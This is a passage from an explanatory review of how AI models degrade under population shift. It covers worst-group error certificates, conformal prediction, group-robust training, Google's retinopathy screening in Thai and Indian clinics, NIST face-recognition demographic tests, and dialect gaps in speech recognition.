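| Smallest group considered (α) | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 100% (everyone) | 10% |
| 60% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 19% |
| 20% | 30% |

The worst two fifths are the groups with errors of 30% and 8%, which average 19%. One can also start from the highest acceptable error and find the smallest α that meets it. If the limit is 20%, α is about 37%, because all of the worst group plus five sixths of the next average exactly 20%. The certificate then covers every group that makes up at least 37% of the source. A lower α would mean a more robust product.

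This also gives a guarantee for some new populations. With α at 40%, the 19% limit holds for any target in which no kind of person is more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common as in the source, if the error for each kind of person stays the same. The worst group could therefore grow from 20% of users to 50%. If it grew to 80% and the second-worst group made up the rest, the error would be 25.6%, and the certificate wouldn't cover that target.

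The certificate does not cover people who are absent from the source, because they make up 0% of it, which is below any α a developer could choose. Suppose a sixth group, absent from the source, makes up 10% of the target, and the other 90% meet the condition above. If the product is wrong for everyone in the new group, the overall error could reach 0.9 × 19% + 10% = 27.1%. The developer can calculate this limit only if they know how large the new group is, and if everyone in the target is new, the error could reach 100%.

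A milder version of the same problem arises when a group is present in the test data but rare. The Korean heart program wrongly flagged Kenyans with thick heart muscle or past heart attacks. Such people were probably rare at the Seoul health-check clinic, so a certificate from the Seoul data would have needed a very small α to cover a population where they were common. A small α leaves few cases to average over, so the estimate is imprecise.

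A developer can see whether the model was right for each person, but not μ(Z), the average error for everyone with the same attributes Z. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore train a second model on part of the test data to predict the first model's error from Z. They average the highest predicted errors in the rest of the data and correct for the second model's mistakes.

They tried this on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between people. Errors in the predicted dose varied much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either one alone. With both simple linear regression and more complex models, the error measure for the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average, which a hospital that saw only the average would not have known. The researchers chose 5% because that was the share of the smallest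 racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

They also tested whether they could use the method to choose between models before a shift occurred. They compared four models that identify land or building use in satellite images from WILDS, a collection of datasets for studying shift.

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, adapted to the task | 61% | 56% | 38% |
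| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

On the older images, the DenseNet with invariant training had the best average score on the researchers' error measure, so a developer going by the average would have picked it. CLIP did best in the worst-case evaluation, which used the same older images, and it was the most accurate later. That is good evidence for using worst-case evaluation to compare models. But the best of the four still got 62% of the later African images wrong, so the most robust model available isn't necessarily good enough to release.

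### Lists that should contain the right answer

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee of a different kind, for products that list several possible answers, like those Han and colleagues studied. It works with any model, as Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, explain. For a skin app, the usual method would go like this:

1. The developer collects 1,000 photographs with known diagnoses that the app did not use in training, and looks up the probability that the app gave to each right answer.
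2. The developer finds the probability that 90% of the right answers reached, say 7%.
3. For each new patient, the app lists every condition to which it gives a probability of at least 7%.

If new patients come from the same population as those in the 1,000 photographs, about 90% of the lists will contain the right condition. This share, which statisticians call the coverage, is an average over all patients, so it may be much lower for a particular group or disease.

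Average coverage can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if coverage within each group stays the same. Suppose the 7% cutoff covers the right answer for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. If 80% of patients in the source population are younger, coverage there is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If only 30% are younger in the target population, coverage falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%.

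In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed applying importance weighting to the cutoff. In this example, older patients in the calibration data would count for more and younger ones for less, and the developer would lower the cutoff until it covered 90% of the weighted cases. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct. For photographs, the developer has to estimate the weights, which is difficult when the two populations differ a lot.

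Correia and Louizos limit how much the shift could reduce coverage, without estimating how common each input is. The right answer for an unlabelled target photograph is unknown, but the model gives every possible answer a probability, so the right answer's probability must lie between the lowest and the highest. They use this range to calculate a limit on the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible coverage targets, and measure the difference between the two populations by optimal transport. They then choose weights for the source cases that make this limit as small as possible. A second version uses a narrower range that usually contains the true probability but isn't certain to, and it performed better in most of their tests.

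The table shows each method's coverage for a 90% target, with the average list length in brackets. The results in the first column are for photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. For the other columns, the researchers added distortions such as fog and noise to photographs from ImageNet, which show 1,000 kinds of object.

| Method | Animal photographs | Mild distortion | Severe distortion |
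|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% (24) | 79% (3) | 30% (3) |
| Estimated weights | 80% (26) | 84% (5) | 48% (29) |
| Optimal transport, second version | 88% (46) | 95% (29) | 84% (266) |
| Best possible, using target labels | 90% (52) | 90% (11) | 90% (339) |

Without a correction, the lists hardly grew as the photographs got worse. A user with severely distorted photographs would still have seen three suggestions, without knowing that they included the right answer less than a third of the time. The optimal-transport method prevented most of this loss of coverage, but coverage didn't reach 90% under severe distortion, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will. The method can also make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift first.

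The bottom row shows that even with target labels, reaching 90% coverage under severe distortion took lists of 339 objects out of 1,000, which are too long to be useful.

A repair can also fail when a second kind of shift appears. Correia and Louizos tested an earlier method that lengthens the lists when the model's predictions for the target inputs look uncertain. Under severe distortion, this method reached 86% coverage, slightly more than the optimal-transport method. When the researchers also changed how common each object was, its coverage fell to 31%, while the optimal-transport method stayed at about 84%.

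### Certificates for products that can decline to answer

Some products answer only when they are confident and pass the rest to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) studies certificates for such products. A typical certificate states, with a chosen level of confidence, that at least 90% of the answers the product gives are right. The researchers simulated two kinds of shift on a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, which had to work out what each user wanted.

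In the first simulation, the assistant was not built to handle 30% of the requests, and the share of its answers that were right fell to 75%. Reweighting the source cases with the true frequencies raised this share to 94%, but the assistant then answered only 46% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the frequencies, it answered 69% of requests and 87% of those answers were right, below the 90% target.

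In the second simulation, the requests stayed the same but some confident answers that had been right became wrong, which is concept shift. Reweighting can't help here, because the inputs haven't changed. At a severity of 5%, new labels from the target restored the share of right answers to 91%, and the assistant answered about half of the requests. At 10%, no trial produced a certificate even with new labels, and the assistant declined every request. A monitor that looked up the right answer for 5% of requests detected a 2.5% shift within the test period only 11% of the time.

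Both simulations made artificial changes to one kind of data, so the exact figures won't apply to medical products, but the difference between the simulations probably will.

Certificates for separate groups also need many labelled cases. Suppose 5% of a product's answers are wrong and the certificate must show that the error rate is below 10%. Priye and colleagues calculate that, for an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate for one group, the developer needs 179 cases that the product answered. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases, or about 670,000 in total. A product that is only slightly better than the standard may therefore never get a certificate.

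### Training for the worst group

A developer who finds that a product does badly in its worst group may try to train a better one. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the training examples, so a group that makes up 2% of the data has little influence on the result. Group-robust optimization instead minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model that minimizes max(error in group 1, ..., error in group K)

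In practice, the training program gives each group a weight. After each batch of examples, it multiplies the weight by exp(η · the group's error), where η controls the speed. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model to reduce the weighted error. For the five groups with errors of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30%, with η set to 1, the worst group's weight rises from 20% to 24% after one step. It would reach 75% after ten steps if the errors didn't change. As the model improves on that group, the weight moves to others.

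Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested whether robust optimization helps patients. They used records from about 212,000 Stanford patients and two sets of intensive-care records to train models that predict death in hospital, long stays and readmission. They defined groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. They tried five versions of robust optimization, as well as training a separate model for each group, showing the model equal numbers of examples from every group, and choosing the model settings that worked best for the group with the worst results.

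With few exceptions, no method did better than ordinary training on all the data. The ordinary model for predicting deaths at Stanford had an AUC of 0.83 overall but only 0.73 for patients aged 18 to 29 and those aged 75 or over, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Equal sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and robust optimization slightly improved it for the oldest patients. But robust optimization with age groups made predictions worse for some groups, particularly younger patients. The simpler alternatives usually did better than robust optimization.

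One likely reason is that the group with the highest error isn't always the one where a model can improve most. In the Stanford data, the usual measure of error was higher in groups where more people died, because their outcomes were harder to predict, and it had little to do with how well the model ranked patients within each group. Giving a group more weight in training can't supply information that its records lack. One version, which Pfohl and colleagues adjusted for how common death was in each group, did less damage across age groups than the others but still didn't beat ordinary training.

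The comparison doesn't show how robust training affects performance at a new hospital, because all the groups were present in the training data and the researchers tested each model on other patients from the same database. They also used large datasets, and robust methods might help more when a group is very small.

Later evidence from populations that did change is no more encouraging. On the WILDS satellite images in the table above, the DenseNet with invariant training, which penalizes a model for relying on patterns that differ between groups, was 2 points less accurate than the ordinary version, both overall and in Africa. In TableShift, robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between populations mainly by lowering accuracy on the source population. CLIP, pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures, did better on the satellite images, which fits the view that broader data help. Pfohl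 and colleagues similarly conclude that to improve predictions for a particular group of patients, a developer may have to collect more records from that group or more useful information about each person.

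## The view that the setting matters as much as the model

People who hold the fifth view judge a product by more than its model's answers, unlike those who hold the views described so far. A clinic using a screening product also relies on a camera, a room, an internet connection, a nurse who takes the photographs and a specialist who sees the patients it flags. Developers usually test the model on data that other people have already collected, so the model can pass the test while the product as a whole fails.

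A hypothetical example shows how the setting can matter as much as the model. Suppose 80% of people with an eye disease get a photograph that the software can read, and the rest go home without a result. The software flags 95% of those with readable photographs, and 60% of the people it flags reach a specialist. Then 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 46% of the people with the disease, reach a specialist. A better model that flags 99% would raise this only to 48%. Keeping the old model but getting 80% of the flagged people to a specialist would raise it to 61%.

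The standard example is Google's algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Researchers have tested it on stored photographs, in working clinics and after years of routine use. Google and its partner hospitals produced most of this research, including the unfavorable findings.

### Stored photographs from Thailand

The algorithm, known as ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), grades a photograph of the back of the eye on a scale from no retinopathy to proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, which often causes blindness if untreated. It also looks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google developed ARDA with more than 130,000 images from EyePACS, an American collection, and from three Indian hospitals. Patients in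 Thailand were therefore a new population for it.

Thailand also needed the help, because it had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. A national programme that began in 2013 aimed to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients in each region, but had never screened even half of them in a year.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the algorithm on the programme's photographs of 7,517 patients and compared it with the doctors, nurses and technicians who grade such photographs in Thailand's 13 health regions. On 25,326 gradable images, the algorithm caught 96.8% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, and the graders caught 73.4%. The algorithm's specificity was 95.6%, slightly below the graders' 98.0%.

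The 96.8% figure for the algorithm's sensitivity is probably too high. Retinal specialists re-examined the photographs on which the algorithm and the grader disagreed about referral, but where the two agreed, the study mostly accepted their shared answer. When specialists checked a 5% sample of those shared answers, they confirmed about 96%. The other 4% matter because there were so many shared answers. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 86.2% for the algorithm and 61.1% for the graders.

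The researchers also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15%, as ungradable because the grader, the algorithm or both had judged them too poor to read. They left out patients whose other retinal diseases would have prevented a clear grade. They acknowledge that both exclusions may have inflated the results. The study also required photographs from both 2015 and 2017, so it included nobody who had attended only one of the two screenings.

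A clinic has to decide what to do with people whose photographs the software can't read. Suppose they make up 15% of patients and have the disease as often as everyone else. If the clinic sends them all home, the share of ill people it catches falls from 96.8% to about 82%. If it refers them all, it misses none of the ill people among them, but the share of healthy people it sends to a specialist rises from 4.4% to about 19%. The published sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

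The clinic also cannot assume that people with unreadable photographs are healthy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 10% had retinopathy and 28% had unreadable photographs again. People with unreadable photographs were also older than those with readable ones.

A quality filter can also hide population shift. It tends to remove the photographs that differ most from the clear ones used in training, so accuracy on the rest stays high. The shift appears as a higher rejection rate, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

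*Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2020) also tested the algorithm on stored Thai photographs, taken at two screenings two years apart. The algorithm's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% at the first screening and 90.1% at the second, according to a table in Brant and colleagues' paper. Sensitivity may have dropped because patients with obvious disease went for treatment after the first screening, leaving harder cases for the second, but the difference could also be due to chance.

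Tests like these can show whether an algorithm works on Thai eyes and Thai cameras. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports that the cameras in this programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels. The tests can also show how many photographs are unreadable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had allowed for 20% of photographs being unreadable when they planned the size of their study, so Google had reason to expect many rejections. But stored photographs couldn't show how those rejections would affect patients and nurses.

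### Eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They visited regularly for eight months and studied how the clinics worked before and after the software arrived.

In the old routine, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, usually in batches covering several weeks. The reply typically took another one or two weeks. Most nurses felt they could tell whether a retina was abnormal but couldn't judge how serious the problem was. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Nurses hoped to learn from the software, and some wanted to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

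The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that connection problems at some clinics forced patients to come back another day.

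The study's rules required a patient whose photograph the software rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work or finding a car. Nurses found this frustrating when they had seen no sign of disease themselves. They spent time retaking or editing photographs so that the software would accept them. Some nurses, worried that referrals would burden patients, discouraged people from joining the study.

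The researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists would first review unreadable images alongside the patient's records, and the clinic would no longer refer these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The system also let nurses identify positive cases at once and refer those patients sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

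Field observation can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. An accuracy study records the software's answer and the right answer, so it leaves out a patient whom a nurse talked out of taking part. But watching nurses work doesn't measure the software's sensitivity or specificity, and 11 clinics in two provinces can't show how common each problem is across Thailand. Nurses may also behave differently, or complain less, when their observers work for the company that made the software.

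### Live patients in Thailand

Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy in clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results from nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its reading and a referral recommendation during the visit. For the 7,651 patients in the analysis, the researchers used a sample of images graded by American specialists to estimate an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening disease, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%.

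As a safety measure, Thai retinal specialists also read every image. Their sensitivity was 84.8%, lower than the system's, and their specificity was almost the same. Their review protected patients from the software's mistakes, but because of it the study can't show how a clinic would do without specialists checking the images. Thailand has only about 200 retinal specialists, and the software is supposed to save their time.

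This design could detect errors on new photographs taken by the staff who would use the product, and it tested whether the system could give results during a visit. But it left out people whose eyes the clinic couldn't photograph, people with certain earlier diagnoses or treatments, and people with other eye diseases that needed referral. If nurses at these sites discouraged patients who would struggle to travel, the study would have missed some of them too.

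The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That figure combines retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph. A 2026 review in *Retinal Physician* reports that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images in this study. If that range reflects differences between clinics, the same model would have been far more useful at some than at others.

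Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the study, argue that the study didn't establish that instant results made patients more likely to attend their referrals, or that the system saved resources. They also note that the graders in Thailand's existing programme are not retinal specialists, so a cheaper version of the workflow that used those graders might have lower specificity. And if the health system has no capacity to treat the people identified by screening, more screening may not save their sight.

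### After 600,000 screenings in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a partner of Google and its sister company Verily, has used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. To check ARDA's performance, Brant and colleagues took random samples of the screening photographs about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph. The final sample contained one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites.

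For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% on gradable photographs. For the broader category of sight-threatening disease, which is the closest comparison with the Thai clinics, the figures were 95.9% and 94.9%. The photographs came from three makes of camera, and the sample included people with other eye diseases, whom the test on stored Thai images had left out. But it omitted photographs on which the three graders couldn't agree, and these were probably harder than average.

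The study is good evidence that the algorithm still read photographs accurately after years of routine use. It is weaker evidence about release to a new population, because three Indian hospitals had supplied training images, and Google names Aravind among the partners it began the research with. All the patients in the study came from one state.

Unreadable photographs remained common. The software couldn't grade 20.9% of the sample for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists couldn't grade 13.1%. Older patients' photographs were more often unreadable, perhaps because cataracts and small pupils make the retina harder to photograph.

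The photographer's skill may also matter. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on an American comparison in which medical assistants took the photographs in primary care and trained photographers took them in specialty clinics. The patients may have differed too, so the gap between the two settings doesn't measure skill alone.

| Photographs | Share unreadable |
|---|---|
| Thailand, stored images (software, grader or both) | 15% |
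| Thailand, live clinics (software) | 8–39% |
| India, patients aged 60 or under (software) | 14.9% |
| India, patients over 60 (software) | 32.5% |
| United States, specialty clinics | 14.5% |
| United States, primary care | 42.5% |

Aravind's rule was to refer anyone with an unreadable eye, macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy. Judging by the counts in the sample, roughly half of the photographs that qualified for referral did so because the software couldn't read them. Under this rule, every patient in the sample with severe or proliferative retinopathy qualified for referral, even the four whom the software had wrongly graded as moderate. Brant and colleagues therefore report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0% for severe disease.

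That rate counts referrals, and the study didn't track how many patients went. The review in *Retinal Physician* describes a randomized trial in which young people with diabetes either had AI screening during a clinic visit or got a standard referral to an eye-care provider. All of the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The 22% figure may differ for older patients in India or Thailand. But if most people don't act on a referral, a clinic that refers everyone with an unreadable photograph will leave many of them unexamined.

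### The engineering reply

Some people accept all of this evidence but draw a narrower conclusion. They say poor lighting and slow uploads are ordinary faults that a competent team will find and fix. In his letter *From Proof of Concept to Production*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng took the Thai findings as a sign that the field needs to get better at turning proofs of concept into working products. Google drew similar lessons from its own experience, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* recommends careful validation in real clinics and monitoring after launch. On this view, a team that has done the engineering and tested the product locally doesn't need a separate theory of the setting.

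The Thai case partly supports this. The researchers saw that automatic referral was causing needless trips, and they changed the rule during the study. But the new rule adds work for specialists, who are in short supply. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million diabetic patients each year and a fifth had unreadable photographs, specialists would have 540,000 sets of images to review. That is 2,700 a year for each of the 200 retinal specialists, or 360 each if all 1,500 ophthalmologists shared the work. The change could still be worthwhile, because this is much less work than reading everyone's photographs.

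The rejections themselves are harder to prevent. Brant and colleagues chose a strict quality threshold to keep the readings accurate, though they say each institution could in principle have its own. Google could lower the threshold, but that would let in some photographs that specialists also consider unreadable. In the earlier Thai study, specialists reviewed a sample of images on which the software and the local grader disagreed about quality, and they sided with the software 71% of the time. In India, staff took up to three photographs of each eye and dilated the pupils if none was readable, yet the software still couldn't grade a fifth of the sample. Cheaper equipment may make the problem worse. Another study of retinal algorithms in India cites a drop of about 20% in gradable images with handheld cameras and undilated pupils.

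Some kinds of local test would catch more of these problems than others. A hospital that ran the software on its own past photographs would learn how many the software rejects. Running it in silent mode, where staff don't see the results, would also reveal slow uploads. But neither test would have shown nurses discouraging patients from taking part, because nobody would be waiting for an answer or facing an unnecessary journey. To catch that, even the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues want would have to include a period of supervised live use, with someone watching what staff and patients do.

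The reply is therefore right that engineers can fix many of these faults, but in Thailand they needed field observation to learn which ones mattered. A software team can't fix some of the remaining problems, such as a shortage of specialists or patients who can't afford to travel. A developer also can't infer from a successful launch in one country how severe those problems are in another.

These problems will matter more as the product spreads. In February 2025, Jackie Wang, Google's country director for Thailand, announced a plan with the company Perceptra to provide about a million free screenings in underserved Thai communities over ten years. If the software rejected photographs there as often as it did in the Indian sample, about 200,000 screenings would end without a reading, and the clinics would have to arrange another photograph, a specialist's review or a trip to an eye doctor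 for each of those patients.

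## How large the gaps are in practice, and what causes them

People who hold the five views disagree about how much performance usually drops in a new population, and why. If the drops are small or come from covariate shift, a developer can often rely on broader training data or a prediction from unlabelled inputs. If the right answers change, someone has to collect labels from the new population. Most of the evidence on the size of the drops comes from medicine, face recognition and speech recognition, while the best evidence on their causes comes from census tables. A finding about one kind of product may therefore not hold for another.

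### Medical AI already in use

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, compared AI with clinicians in 171 studies of medical AI that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. The studies covered 209,772 patients. Some studies tested a model in the country or city where it was developed, and others tested it in a different one.

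| Place of the test | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city | 82.9% | 77.3% | 5.6 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 |

AI accuracy was 8.8 points lower in other places. This isn't a performance gap in the sense used so far, because the two rows cover different products and diseases, and the cases in other places may have been harder. Comparing the AI with clinicians gives a partial check, since both judged the same cases in each study. Clinicians' accuracy was only 1 point lower in other places, and much harder cases should have lowered it by much more. So at least part of the AI's drop probably came from the change of place. But the clinicians also differed between studies, and experts judging hard cases can get the same score as junior doctors judging easy ones.

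Chen and colleagues conclude that AI in other places performed comparably to clinicians, because the 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.45). But a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality. That P value implies a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the data are consistent with AI being anywhere from 8 points worse than clinicians to 3.5 points better. In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. That difference was not significant either (P = 0.48), and the same calculation gives a range from about 21 points worse to 10 points better. Only about eight groups of patients came from those countries, and none came from low-income ones.

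AI's lead probably did shrink between the two rows. The two leads differ by 7.8 points, and the published P values imply a standard error of at most 3.4 points for that difference, which puts it at least 2.3 standard errors from zero. This calculation treats the studies as independent, though some of them may have tested the same model. The comparison between the leads is needed because a lead can be significant in one row and not in the other without having shrunk.

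The review has other limits. The search ended in January 2024, so it covers few products built on language models, and it pools studies going back to 2000. Deep-learning models scored 83.9% and simpler ones 78.9%, so some of the drop could be because the tests in other places included more of the simpler models. Chen and colleagues also left out 339 of the 510 eligible studies because those studies gave too little information about patients or performance. The review counts a move from Shanghai to Beijing the same as one from Shanghai to Lagos, so its averages can't show how much performance drops between countries.

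### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

Even when the same product is tested in both places, several causes can contribute to the gap in results. The vendor and outside testers of the Epic sepsis model, for example, defined sepsis differently.

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recent case from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. Researchers used public datasets from Asia to train a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies using a woman's age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. They then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

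| Measure | Asian data | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Calibration error (points) | 4.5 | 23.4 |

At the same specificity, the model missed about 4% of high-risk women in the Asian data and 25% in Nigeria. Its calibration error, the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies, was 23 points, which is very large. The model still ranked women by risk reasonably well, since its AUC of 0.865 is higher than many hospital models achieve on their own patients. Yesil reports that recalibration helped and that plain logistic regression held up better in Nigeria than the complex model, which combined several methods.

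Label shift can't fully explain the gap, because a change in the share of women at high risk wouldn't change the AUC. Either women with a given level of risk looked different in the Nigerian records, or the hospitals judged risk differently from whoever labelled the Asian data. The choice of training data also mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on data from the Kaggle and UCI repositories had an AUC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on data from the Mendeley repository had 0.816.

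Duplicate records can also inflate the score on the source population. The researchers removed 1,987 duplicates from their data, more than the 1,524 outside records they went on to use. A developer who left the duplicates in could test a model on women it had already seen in training, which would make the gap look larger.

The worst result was for the third of women with the highest blood glucose, roughly 127 people. The AUC in this group was 0.581, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.73, and the model wrongly flagged two thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Yesil describes the group as diabetic, but a woman can be in the top third without having diabetes. If the model relies heavily on glucose, it will rank women less well within any narrow range of glucose, even in the population it was trained on. The AUC for the same group in the Asian data would show how much of the problem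 is specific to Nigeria.

### Face recognition by region

Face recognition is a fairly clean case of covariate shift, because whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on the country. The largest tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

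False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. In slides from 2022, NIST added that some Chinese algorithms had higher false positive rates in Europe.

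Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces were in the training data. They infer this from the pattern of results, since they didn't train any algorithms or analyse causes. The inference is a good one, because if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have made more errors on them too.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive rates differ when one group's similarity scores are higher overall than another's. Because the threshold is the same for everyone, a moderate difference in scores can produce a very large difference in errors. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a normal curve, and the developer chooses a threshold that 3 in 100,000 of these pairs reach, which was the overall false positive rate in one of NIST's tests. That threshold is about 4 standard deviations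 above the average score. In a population whose scores are one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only about 3 above the average, and about 129 pairs in 100,000 reach it, 43 times as many. The ratio is so large partly because false positives are so rare. The same change in scores would raise an error rate of 1% only to about 9%.

The gap in this example is only 0.13 percentage points per comparison, but it becomes much larger in a search, which compares one photograph with everyone in a database. If the database holds 1,000 people and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 3% in the first population and 73% in the second.

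The problem persists in some algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples in which the false alarm rate for searches was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than 3 times the East European rate.

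NIST warns that these ratios depend on who is in the database. Its test database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a search is more likely to produce a false match when the database holds more people who resemble the person being searched for. If false matches come mostly from that person's own group and rise in proportion to the group's size, equal numbers would lower the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raise the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. Both ratios would still be very large, but they would be much closer to each other.

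False negatives depend more on the photograph. On American police photographs, taken with a standard set-up, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. On lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or short people at an angle. Grother and colleagues point out that the police result could also reflect the time between photographs. Still, the reversal fits the view that the setting matters as much as the model.

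The tests are also evidence that better models can close gaps. In 2019, a few developers' search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and one of those algorithms was among the most accurate NIST had tested. A buyer can't assume that a given product uses one of them, but this is unusually easy to check. Photographs of 1,000 different people of similar age, sex and origin form 499,500 pairs, none of which should match. At the two rates in the example above, a buyer who tested 1,000 people from each population would see about 15 false matches in one and about 640 in the other.

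### Speech recognition by dialect

Speech recognition is similar, since a sentence has the same correct transcript whoever says it. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was almost twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025).

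*A Sociophonetic Analysis* cites evidence that the difference comes mainly from pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar, because systems made more errors on African American speech even when the words were the same. The paper examines eleven features of pronunciation across several commercial systems. In some African American speech, for instance, the vowel in "time" is closer to "tahm", and speakers may shorten groups of consonants. Training data drawn mostly from mainstream American English contains few examples of these sounds.

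Later research has found differences among more groups. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study of four groups in the US Pacific Northwest. Error rates were lowest for white speakers, followed by African American speakers, members of the Yakama (a Native American people) and Chicano speakers. The paper also describes a study in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. These people all live in the same country and speak English, so a company that tested its product only by country or language would miss the differences.

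If the cause is mainly unfamiliar pronunciation, adding recordings from the missing speakers should help. Adding more audio regardless of who is speaking may not be enough. *A Sociophonetic Analysis* cites work from 2024 in which models that learn from untranscribed recordings still performed poorly on African American speech.

### Splitting a gap into its causes

One can rule out most concept shift for faces and speech by thinking about the task, but for a product that predicts illness or income, one has to measure how much each cause contributes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method for doing this.

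The method compares the two populations only on the inputs they share. Write p(x) for how common an input is in the source and q(x) for how common it is in the target. DISDE defines a shared mix of inputs in which each x has a weight proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This is large for inputs that are common in both populations and zero for inputs missing from either. Let A be the product's error rate on the shared mix with the source's right answers, and B its error rate on the same mix with the target's right answers. Then

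target error − source error = (A − source error) + (B − A) + (target error − B)

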